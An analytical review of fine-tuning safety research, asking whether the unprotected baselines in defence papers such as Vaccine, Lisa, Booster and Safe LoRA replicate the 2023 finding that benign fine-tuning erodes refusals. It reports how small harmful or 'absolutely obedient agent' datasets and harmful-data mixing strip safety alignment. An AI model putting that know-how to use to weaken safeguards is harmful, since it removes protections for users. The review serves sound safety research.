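# Unprotected baselines in fine-tuning defence papers as replications of safety erosion

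## What did the original study find, and how do defence papers repeat it?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but does not stop it from writing out a bomb recipe. A later stage, called alignment, brings its behaviour closer to what people want. The two common methods are instruction tuning, where the model trains on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate answers and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Among other things, alignment teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as how to launder money.

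Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and customers often do it themselves. A company that wants a chatbot for high-school students can train a general model on a few thousand tutoring conversations. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune models or had announced that they would, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks Customizing Foundation Models Fine Tuning* (2024). The brief called such features "fundamentally at odds with the safety guardrails" of the original models. It drew on a study by the same researchers from three months earlier.

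The worry is easy to see in the arithmetic of fine-tuning. Each training example has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. Training looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes the target answers as probable as possible, which means minimising

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

over the dataset. No term in that sum concerns refusal. If the data contain no harmful requests, the old refusals survive only so far as Δθ happens to leave them alone. In full-parameter fine-tuning every weight can change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead, which is much cheaper.

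To find out whether refusals survive fine-tuning, researchers give the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it complies with. The lists contain hundreds of requests, so researchers usually leave the counting to an automated judge, which may be another language model, a trained classifier, or just a list of stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry".

### The benign experiment of 2023

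Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied two aligned models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. In the attack experiments, ten openly harmful training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples with no toxic content, which trained the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent", raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. But later papers keep rerunning the experiments that used data nobody meant as an attack.

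The team used three public datasets for this benign fine-tuning. Alpaca holds about 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. Dolly holds some 15,000 records written by Databricks employees. LLaVA-Instruct pairs 80,000 instructions with images and is used to turn a text model into one that also accepts images. The team removed examples containing safety-related phrases from Alpaca and Dolly to imitate a customer who takes no special care over safety. This removed 1,902 examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, leaving about 50,000 and 14,624 respectively.

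The team then trained all of Llama-2-7b-Chat's parameters for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The batch size was 128, so the weights changed once per 128 examples, and the learning rate, which scales each change, was 2×10⁻⁵. These were the officially recommended settings. They gave roughly 390 weight updates on Alpaca and about 114 on Dolly, which is little training by the usual standards for models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team could control only the number of epochs.

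The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the team took from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, including malware, fraud, physical harm, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. OpenAI's policy also restricted legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions. The team sensibly left these out because the aligned models already complied with most such requests, so there were few refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

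GPT-4 graded each answer using the usage policy, the request and a rubric from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model carries out the request in full). Qi and colleagues report the mean grade, which they call the harmfulness score, and the share of answers graded 5, which they call the harmfulness rate. The rate excludes answers that contain prohibited material but do not quite do what the user wanted, because these get a 4.

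To check GPT-4's grading, four of the study's authors graded 400 answers themselves. On the five-point scale, their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was a moderate 0.539. It rose to 0.792 when they reduced the grades to harmful or not harmful, with the cutoff at 3. Neither figure exactly measures agreement on the harmfulness rate, which uses a cutoff of 5, and all 400 answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, none from Llama.

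The results for benign fine-tuning were these. Erosion, in the last column, is the rate after fine-tuning minus the starting rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness score, before → after | Starting rate | Rate after | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% | 16.1% | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% | 12.1% | 11.5 |
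| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% | 18.8% | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% | 31.8% | 26.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 19.4 |

Llama-2-7b-Chat complied fully with one request out of 330 before training on Alpaca and with 53 after it. Most of the other 277 answers were still refusals. If all of them had received a grade of 1, the mean would be 1.64, and the actual mean of 1.79 leaves room for only a modest number of intermediate grades. Benign fine-tuning therefore did far less damage than training on ten harmful examples, but it still did noticeable damage. The LLaVA-Instruct row may not reflect the training data alone, since the team also attached a visual encoder to the model and fed it random noise as the image during the test.

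After fine-tuning on each benign dataset, both models complied with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more often than with requests in other harmful categories. Qi and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety data covered some categories better than others, but they acknowledge that the original training text could be responsible.

They also ran the Alpaca models on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, using a keyword list to judge the responses. The rate rose from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both increases are smaller than those in the table, with Llama's about a third of the size. The team supplied these numbers to give other researchers something to check against, because it did not make its own 330 requests generally available.

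Qi and colleagues offer two guesses about why harmless data erodes safety. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training that rewards only helpfulness may work against harmlessness. In a later experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that the model under test, Llama-3.2-1B, had written itself. Fine-tuning on those answers raised harmfulness only slightly, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions harmfulness had fallen. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seems to come mostly from the new content or its format.

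### Learning rate, batch size, epochs and repeats

How much does the 16.1% depend on the recommended settings? Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. The harmfulness rate started at 0.3% each time and ended here:

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
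| 5×10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

With the same model, data, test and judge, the measured harm ranges from 15.8% to 46.4% depending on the learning rate and batch size, which a customer might set without much thought. That range is wider than the whole spread of results in the main experiment. The higher learning rate roughly doubles the harm at every batch size. Smaller batches also raise it, but only below 64. The 2023 version of *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, said that larger learning rates and smaller batches "generally" make things worse. The 2024 conference version drops "generally", but the numbers are unchanged and fit the earlier wording better.

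A smaller batch also means more updates per epoch, eight times as many at 16 as at 128, so the table combines the effects of batch size and number of updates. The runs with more epochs help to separate them. At batch size 128, Llama's rate went from 16.1% to 16.7% to 13.0% over one, three and five epochs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 31.8% to 27.3% to 23.0%, so more training alone did not increase harm. Qi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which would make the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. In two other open models, however, Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with further epochs.

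LoRA gave 25.2% on Alpaca, against 16.1% for full-parameter training, but most of that gap may have little to do with LoRA itself. The LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and full-parameter training at batch size 16 had already reached 23.6%.

All of these figures are single values. Qi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, no spread across seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and no error bars. They set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the answers but none from the training. Readers can calculate some of the uncertainty themselves. If the 330 requests are a random sample from a larger pool, a rate of 16.1% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That is far too small to explain the rise from 0.3%, but it is large enough to make the ranking of Alpaca above Dolly for Llama uncertain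 and the difference between batch sizes 64 and 128 uninterpretable.

Measuring how much the results vary by chance requires repeating the training. Researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost, according to Fraser and colleagues, who trained five models per setting with different seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Still, in every run of the two open models, this share was higher after fine-tuning than before. The 2023 figures likewise seem to be good evidence of a rise but weak evidence of its exact size in any one setting.

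### The three arms of a defence paper

A defence paper proposes a way to keep a model safe through fine-tuning. To show that the method works, the paper usually tests the original model alongside two fine-tuned versions, one without the defence and one with it. Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and SafeLoRA, four defences from 2024, all include an undefended run.

Qi and colleagues ran a small test themselves, mixing safety data (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the Alpaca examples used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo.

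| Arm | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, unprotected | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca with 250 safety examples | 21.8% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca with 500 safety examples | 19.7% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples | 22.1% |

The unprotected arm is the benign experiment, with the same numbers. Another team that uses this design to test its own defence must also fine-tune an aligned model in the ordinary way and count the harmful answers, even if nobody on the team thinks of this as replication. The defence literature therefore contains replications that few people have recognised as such.

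The benefit of a defence is the unprotected rate minus the defended rate, here 31.8 minus 19.7, or 12.1 points. Erosion is the unprotected rate minus the original model's rate, here 31.8 minus 5.5, or 26.3 points. A defence paper can therefore show its benefit without reporting the original model's rate. Without that rate, though, readers can't treat the unprotected baseline as a replication, because a harmfulness rate measured only after fine-tuning doesn't show whether fine-tuning raised it.

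Measuring how much training erodes a model's safety requires testing the model both before and after. Suppose Team A's unprotected model answers 2% of harmful requests before training on harmless data and 18% afterwards, while Team B's goes from 43% to 40%. Team A has found 16 points of erosion, but Team B's model was never very safe and became 3 points safer. If both teams reported only the later figures, Team B's result would look like stronger confirmation that the training erodes safety.

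Differences in percentage points are more stable than ratios when the starting rate is near zero. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate on Alpaca rose 53-fold because the model complied with only one request at the start. Had it complied with two, the increase would have been about 26-fold, while the difference would have changed by only 0.3 points. Comparing differences between models with very different starting rates still needs care, because a model that starts at 60% can rise by at most 40 points.

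### Which unprotected runs count as replications

The model has to be aligned when fine-tuning begins. A model without safety training has no refusals to lose, so harmful answers after fine-tuning are not evidence of erosion. The best evidence of alignment is a low starting rate of harmful answers on the paper's own test, which is more reliable than the model's label. For example, Fraser and colleagues describe their two open models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the download pages for the plain pretrained releases of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, which Meta and Mistral publish separately from the instruction-tuned ones. If they used those files, their rerun began with models that had little alignment to erode. The one plainly safety-trained model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, became less harmful after fine-tuning.

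The training data must contain nothing harmful. Many defence papers study attacks and mix a share of harmful examples, the harmful ratio *p*, into the data. Only their results for *p* = 0, the clean column, bear on benign fine-tuning. The rule is strict because ten harmful examples were enough to take Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0%. It also excludes data designed to weaken refusals without toxic words, such as the "obedient agent" examples, which neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged.

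Stray safety examples can have the opposite effect on a baseline, making the erosion look too small. Adding 250 of them to about 50,000 Alpaca examples, or 0.5% of the data, was accompanied by a fall from 31.8% to 21.8%. Alpaca as released contains 1,902 examples that matched the team's safety phrases, though these are a different kind of example from the 250 and some may not be refusals. A paper that trains on unfiltered Alpaca may still have a slightly protected baseline unintentionally.

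Researchers also have to use the same requests, judge, counting rule, system prompt and prompt template to measure safety before and after fine-tuning. The system prompt alone can shift the result. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8%, 4.5% and 5.5% on the same 330 requests under three different system prompts. Qi and colleagues kept the prompt the same before and after fine-tuning for this reason. A paper that takes its starting rate from one set-up and its final rate from another could overstate or understate the erosion by a few points.

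Finally, a baseline counts as a replication only if someone ran the experiment again. Authors sometimes copy a baseline from an earlier paper's table to save computing time. Counting the copy, even if it is accurate, would mean counting one training run twice. A citation is not a new measurement either. *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) cites the 2023 study for the claim that benign fine-tuning can weaken alignment, and adds that the choice of benign examples matters. This shows that researchers still use the finding three years later.

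### Direct and conceptual replication

Psychologists have debated what counts as a replication for longer than machine-learning researchers have, but FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, part of a handbook from a network for open and reproducible research, states that there is still no consensus on terms. The usual distinction between direct and conceptual replication is enough here. In a direct replication, according to FORRT's *Direct replication*, researchers collect new data and follow the original methods as closely as they can. In a conceptual replication, they test the same basic hypothesis, but the measures, the design and the population "may all differ substantially" (Crandall and Sherman, 2016). The line between the two is blurry, and FORRT recommends focusing less on how exact a replication is and more on which differences matter.

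Direct replications are mainly used to catch false positives and false negatives, according to the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*. Conceptual replications are often used to find the conditions under which an effect appears, according to FORRT's *Conceptual replication*.

A direct replication of the 2023 result would need Llama-2-7b-Chat, the filtered Alpaca file, full-parameter training at the recommended settings, the 330 requests and GPT-4 with the same rubric. Most of these are available, though researchers must apply for the requests and the team must approve them. The GPT-3.5 Turbo half is harder to replicate. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication and warned that the company might change its fine-tuning service in response. They accepted that this could make their results harder to reproduce.

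A defence paper has no particular need to match all this. Each uses the model, dataset, training method and judge that suit its defence, so the unprotected baselines will mostly be conceptual replications, with a few coming close to direct ones. Outside the defence literature, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) departs further from the original study by testing models that take sound as input. It covers three models, four benign datasets and two safety tests. The rate of successful harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers reached that maximum with benign recordings they had selected for the purpose, so it shows how much harm benign data can do rather than what an ordinary customer should expect.

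A successful conceptual replication shows that the effect holds under changed conditions, which is in some ways more informative than rerunning the same script, but a failed one has two possible explanations, and readers often can't tell which is right. For example, GPT-4o-mini improved in the tests by Fraser and colleagues. The original finding might not extend to newer models, or OpenAI might have added protections to its fine-tuning service, in which case the run was not an unprotected baseline. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added protections, because the log of their fine-tuning job recorded a safety evaluation.

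## Do the clean baselines of Vaccine, Lisa and Booster show erosion?

Judging by the printed numbers, the clean baselines of *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* do not show erosion. One group at Georgia Tech published all three defences in 2024, and each paper includes a run in which an undefended model trains on harmless data only. After this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of harmful requests in *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), 34.6% in *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and 1.3% in *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The high rates in *Vaccine* and *Lisa* do not seem to come from the harmless training, since the Lisa model was already at 33.9% beforehand and the Vaccine model was probably near 50%.

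### An aligned model made in the laboratory

Vaccine and Booster change how a developer aligns a model, while Lisa changes the fine-tuning that follows. Testing a new alignment method requires aligning a model with it, so the group starts from the base Llama2-7B, which Meta released without safety training. Qi and colleagues started from the chat model, which Meta had already aligned.

In the first stage, the group uses LoRA to train the base model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then merges the added matrices into the model's weights. These pairs come from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled safe or unsafe. In the second stage, the group trains a fresh set of LoRA matrices on *n* examples that stand in for a customer's upload. A share *p* of them are harmful requests with harmful answers, also from BeaverTails, and the rest come from an ordinary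 task. For the test, the model answers harmful BeaverTails requests that it did not see in training, and the BeaverTails moderation classifier flags the unsafe answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers flagged.

The undefended arm is labelled SFT because both stages use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Vaccine* and *Lisa* also have an arm that skips the first stage and trains the base model directly on the customer's data. This unaligned arm cannot show erosion, but it is useful for comparing the papers.

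The ordinary task is usually SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The prompt includes the instruction "respond only positive or negative", so every training answer is one word. The group also uses news classification (AG News), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general instructions (AlpacaEval), but its clean columns are for SST-2.

All three papers set *p* to 0.1 by default, which means 100 harmful examples among 1,000 in *Vaccine* and *Booster*, and 500 among 5,000 in *Lisa*. Most of their undefended scores therefore measure the effect of an attack. The table gives the harmful scores for the undefended arm on SST-2.

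| Paper | Before fine-tuning | *p* = 0 (clean) | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | not printed | 48.6 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Lisa | 33.9 | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| Booster | plotted, not printed | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 61.7 |

The columns with harmful data show that the test can detect a loss of safety. In *Booster*, including 50 harmful examples among 1,000 raised the score to 21.9%, so the low clean score does not come from a classifier that misses everything.

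### Finding the starting rates

*Lisa* is the only one of the three papers that reports a score for the undefended Llama2-7B model before fine-tuning. That score, 33.9%, appears in an appendix table about a different attack. A second figure, 34.0%, comes from an experiment that divides the second stage between alignment data and customer data, and is the score when all the steps went to alignment data. Erosion on clean SST-2 is therefore 0.7 points by the appendix figure and 0.6 by the other. The appendix figure is better because the 34.0% model had received extra alignment training.

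The test in *Lisa* has 1,000 requests, so a rise of 0.7 points means seven more flagged answers. Sampling error on a score of 34% is about three points either way, so chance could easily explain the rise.

*Booster* gives a starting rate for another base model, Google's Gemma2-9B (1.5%), but shows the one for Llama2-7B only as a point on a graph. A starting rate cannot be below zero, so if a model ends at 1.3%, its rate has risen by at most 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues write of the graph that the score "will not be affected much via fine-tuning on a pure SST2 dataset". They also tracked the model's loss on harmful answers, which is high when the model assigns those answers a low probability. Training on SST-2 raised this loss slightly, so if anything the harmful answers became a little less likely, whereas erosion would make them more likely.

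*Vaccine* does not report a starting harmful score for the undefended model, but the results for EWC (elastic weight consolidation), an older method that penalises weights for moving away from their earlier values, give a good indication of it. The EWC arm starts from an ordinarily aligned model, and its harmful score was exactly 50.6% at every share of harmful data from 0 to 20%, so fine-tuning probably did not move it from its starting value. If so, the undefended model also started near 50.6% and ended two points lower after clean fine-tuning, a difference well within the sampling error of a 500-request test.

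*Vaccine* does report scores for the model aligned with the Vaccine method, 43.8% before fine-tuning and 42.4% after fine-tuning on clean SST-2. That model had the defence, so it is not an unprotected baseline, but the result suggests the same conclusion.

Huang and colleagues themselves conclude in a footnote that fine-tuning without harmful data "cannot efficiently break down the alignment" on any of the three datasets they simulated, or at different sample sizes. This claim is broader than the printed scores, which cover clean fine-tuning only on SST-2.

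### Was there enough training to do damage?

A null result means little if the fine-tuning barely changed the model, but these runs made many weight updates. Dividing the number of examples by the batch size and multiplying by 20 epochs gives about 2,000 updates in *Booster*, 4,000 in *Vaccine* and 20,000 in *Lisa*, compared with roughly 390 in the 2023 Alpaca run. The model also learned its task in two of the papers, correctly classifying 94.2% of test sentences in *Vaccine* and 95.3% in *Lisa*.

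However, the updates were small. All three papers use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in the second stage, a tenth of what Qi and colleagues used for LoRA. *Vaccine* explains that a larger learning rate strengthened the harmful effect of fine-tuning without improving task accuracy. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting for a customer, but it means that the baseline uses a learning rate known to erode safety less.

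*Booster*'s undefended model reached only 81.5% accuracy after clean fine-tuning, but 91.7% when 5% of the data was harmful. *Booster* conjectures that the alignment stage had overfitted, leaving a model that also refused harmless questions. If so, clean fine-tuning had not fully removed the model's refusals to classify film reviews, so it is not very surprising that its refusals of dangerous requests survived. The 1.3% is a real null result, but for a model unusually prone to refusing.

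### What one-word answers do to the harmful score

An appendix to *Vaccine* shows that SST-2 is an odd task for measuring safety. After clean fine-tuning, the unaligned model scored lower than the aligned one (34.2% against 48.6%). This seemed backwards, so the researchers re-examined the unaligned model's answers.

The base model's harmfulness score was 72.6% before fine-tuning and about 34% after training on clean SST-2. The score fell because the model had learned to reply with one word, not because it had learned to refuse. Asked how to blind someone temporarily, it answered "blind", and asked about making counterfeit money, it answered "counterfeit". The classifier correctly marked both answers as harmless, since neither would help anyone. When 2% of the training data was harmful, the score was 73.4%. The group attributes this to the harmful examples teaching the model to answer in full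 again.

The group concludes from this that its result "disputes the previous finding" of Qi and colleagues, and that benign fine-tuning "may not necessarily degrade the safety" of a model. The conclusion may well be right, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. The model had no safety training, so there was no alignment to degrade, and its score fell because it had stopped giving usable answers. Qi and colleagues also claimed a loss of safety only "across all evaluated cases" in the sentence the group quotes from their 2023 study, so a result on a new dataset cannot contradict it. The clean scores of the aligned models are much better evidence.

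But the appendix also raises a doubt about those scores. If SST-2 training both weakens a model's refusals and shortens its answers, the model would comply more often but produce less harmful content each time, and the score might stay level while alignment eroded. The results in *Lisa* are some evidence that this did not happen on a large scale. After clean SST-2 training, the unaligned arm finished at 24.1%, while the aligned arm stayed at 34.6%, close to where it had started. A general collapse into one-word answers should have lowered the aligned arm's score as well. Still, the two effects could have cancelled out, and only reading the answers would rule that out.

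*Lisa* also avoids the one-word problem in another run, which fine-tuned the aligned model on a small subset of Alpaca. He, Xia and Henderson chose this subset because it does the most damage to safety while containing nothing openly harmful. The undefended score rose from 33.9% to 34.6%, the same 0.7 points as on SST-2. The small rise is more striking because the run is a stress test rather than a test on ordinary customer data. However, the subset's file name indicates 100 examples, which would give only about 400 small updates at the paper's usual settings.

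*Booster* gives a rough upper limit for GSM8K, where answers run to several sentences. The undefended model scored 14.8% with 5% harmful data. If harmful examples can only raise the score, the model would have scored 14.8% or less after fine-tuning on clean GSM8K. That range is consistent with no erosion, but also with about as much as Llama-2-7b-Chat showed in 2023. The null result is firm for SST-2, but whether clean GSM8K causes erosion remains open.

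### Why the levels differ so much

The three clean scores differ by up to 47 points, although the base model, the task and the classifier are nominally the same. A fourth paper, *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), provides a helpful comparison. It uses the same two stages to test a defence that removes weights after fine-tuning, and its undefended model scored 52.3% on clean SST-2. The settings compare as follows.

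| | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment examples | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Source of safe answers | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | enriched BeaverTails | BeaverTails |
| Alignment epochs | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Alignment learning rate | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 32 | 256 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
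| Fine-tuning learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Test requests | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clean harmful score | 48.6 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 52.3 |

(LoRA rank sets the size of the added matrices, and so how much they can change the model.)

None of the papers explains the gaps, so the explanations below are inferred from the settings and the other arms. The gaps are far too large to be sampling error, which is about 4.4 points either way with 500 requests.

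The gap between *Vaccine* and *Lisa* seems to come mostly from the measurement. The unaligned arms skip the alignment stage, so they cannot differ in alignment data or alignment epochs. In both papers the group trained the base model on 1,000 SST-2 examples with *p* = 0.1, using the same LoRA rank, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but the result was 77.6% in *Vaccine* and 54.5% in *Lisa*. Something else must have changed, such as the choice of test requests, the length of the generated answers or the version of the classifier.

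The scoring scale in *Lisa* also seems to have a lower ceiling. Even when all the fine-tuning data was harmful, the undefended model scored only 52.6%, and the unaligned arm never passed 56% on SST-2. In *Vaccine*, the unaligned arm went above 82%. Dividing each clean undefended score by the unaligned arm's score at *p* = 0.1 gives about 63% in both papers. This is a crude comparison, but it suggests that the two aligned models were about equally unsafe and that their scores differ because the papers' scoring scales differ.

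*Booster*'s undefended model reached 75.3% with 2,500 examples and *p* = 0.1, so a low ceiling on the scores does not explain its 1.3%, which must reflect a much safer aligned model. More alignment training does not explain the difference, since *Booster* used about 10,000 alignment updates, compared with 20,000 in *Vaccine* and 60,000 in *Lisa*. The size of the LoRA matrices does not look like a good explanation either, because *Antidote* used larger ones with the same number of alignment examples and epochs as *Booster* and ended above 50%.

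The alignment data is therefore the most likely cause. *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Antidote* used answers that BeaverTails labels safe, which need not be refusals. For instance, when asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog, the model aligned with the Vaccine method recommended positive reinforcement. *Booster* switched to a version of BeaverTails that Rosati and colleagues had enriched for an earlier defence. The sample answer from the Booster-aligned model is a full refusal that opens with "As a responsible and ethical AI language model". The enriched set seems to have taught the model to refuse, while the original safe answers mostly taught it to reply more mildly. The overfitted refusals of harmless questions are consistent with this. The lower learning rate in the alignment stage may have helped too, and no experiment in these papers separates its effect from that of the data.

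A model should start with a low rate of unsafe answers for its run to count as a replication, and by that test the Vaccine and Lisa models are weak candidates. In *Vaccine*, the alignment stage apparently reduced the base model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 72.6% to only about 50% before fine-tuning on the customer's data. Of the three papers, only *Booster* starts from a model that nearly always answers safely.

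### One nominal setting, several scores

All three papers report an undefended run on SST-2 with *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000, the closest they come to repeating one another. The scores are 55.2% in *Vaccine*, 44.7% in *Lisa* and 33.7% in *Booster*. These runs are not clean, since each includes 100 harmful examples, but they show that the level of a score is a poor guide to how much it changed. The Vaccine model's score was the highest even though it had risen the least, by 6.6 points over its clean score. The Booster model rose 32.4 points to reach the lowest score, and the Lisa model ended about 11 points above its starting rate.

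Scores also differ within a single paper. *Lisa* reports a score of 51.6% for the undefended model at *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 5,000 in its main results, but 46.2% in a later comparison with data filtering. Both tables describe the run in the same terms, and the paper mentions no change of settings. The SST-2 accuracy also differs (94.95% against 94.72%), so these are probably separate runs rather than a misprint. At *p* = 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the scores in the filtering comparison are also six or seven points lower than the corresponding scores elsewhere in the paper. The gap therefore does not look like chance variation from one seed, and an unreported setting probably changed.

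This gap of 5.4 points is about eight times the erosion that *Lisa* shows on clean data. Comparing a starting rate from one table with a final rate from another could therefore produce five points of spurious erosion or improvement. The 33.9% and the 34.6% also come from different tables, but the pair is believable because other scores for models close to the aligned one, such as the 34.0% from the alignment-only run, fall in the same narrow range.

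### Later papers on the same set-up

*Antidote* adds a clean column at a learning rate ten times higher, which should be a harder test of the null result. The undefended model scored 52.3% on clean data, but the table of harmful ratios has no score from before fine-tuning, so erosion cannot be calculated directly. Two other arms, LDIFS and Lisa, start from the same kind of ordinarily aligned model but keep it close to its starting point during fine-tuning. They scored 51.7% and 53.0% on clean data. If the higher learning rate had done much damage, these two arms would probably have suffered less of it and scored clearly lower. Their similar scores suggest a starting score near 52% and little erosion, unless both methods failed to prevent the same damage. With 5% harmful data the undefended score rose to 76.7%, so the clean score had plenty of room to rise.

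Other papers have kept the two-stage design. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which Huang co-wrote, uses it for a version of Vaccine that needs less memory. *Antibody* (2026) still uses it, again aligning Llama-2-7B and scoring it with a moderation model, on 699 BeaverTails requests. By default it fine-tunes on GSM8K, where the training answers are longer than one word, and it averages over three seeds. Both changes would make for better replications, but its default harmful ratio is 0.2, twice that of *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster*.

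*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) starts from an instruction-tuned model and aligns it again on a safety dataset of 5,000 pairs. This should give a lower starting rate than the BeaverTails answers gave a base model in 2024. Here too, the standard experiment mixes harmful examples into the customer's 1,000.

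## What do baselines that start from released chat models show?

Most baselines that start from a released chat model show erosion. They avoid the main weakness of the Vaccine and Lisa baselines because companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba align their chat models before release. On most of the tests below, the model answers fewer than 8% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Unprotected training on general instruction datasets, such as Alpaca or Dolly, usually raises that rate, with increases ranging from about 3 to more than 80 percentage points. Training on one narrow task raises the rate in some models but does not change it in others.

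### The unprotected rows in *Safe LoRA*

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its unaligned base model as the direction of alignment. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, their method finds the layers whose updates deviate most from that direction and projects those updates onto it. The unprotected baseline is ordinary LoRA without this step, and the paper reports four of these baseline runs on harmless data.

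| Model | Data | Harmfulness score, before → after | Starting ASR | ASR after | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.058 → 2.25 | 3.03% | 86.67% | 83.6 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dialogue summaries | 1.058 → 1.27 | 3.03% | 9.70% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogue summaries | 1.097 → 1.16 | 6.36% or 7.27% | 7.27% | 0.9 or 0 |
| Gemma | Dialogue summaries | 1.033 → 1.036 | 2.12% | 1.52% | −0.6 |

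The Alpaca run is close to a direct replication of the 2023 experiment. It uses the same model, the same filtered Alpaca file of 50,098 examples (minus 200 for validation), the same harmful requests and GPT-4's grades from 1 to 5. The main differences are that it uses LoRA instead of full-parameter training and trains for about 50,000 weight updates instead of roughly 390. The mean grade rose by 1.19, compared with 0.74 in the original run, which had almost the same starting point.

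The 86.67% comes from a keyword list that counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, however harmless the answer, so it is a poor basis for comparison with the 2023 results, which all look far smaller. The grades allow a fairer comparison. A 5 is four points above the minimum grade of 1, so with a mean of 2.25, at most 31% of answers can have received a 5. Qi and colleagues found 25.2% with LoRA, so the two results may well be close.

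The dialogue summaries come from SAMSum, a collection of short conversations with a written summary of each. Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 10 successes in 330 requests to 32, a rise too large to be explained by the choice of requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained at most three successes, and Gemma lost two. Both models learned to summarise, with scores for overlap with the reference summaries rising from around 30% to around 50%, so a failure to train doesn't explain these null results. The test could also detect damage, since ASR reached 20.61% for Llama-3 and 93.33% for Gemma when the team added 100 harmful examples to the summaries. Gemma was the most easily damaged of the three models by harmful data, even though the clean summaries alone didn't raise its ASR.

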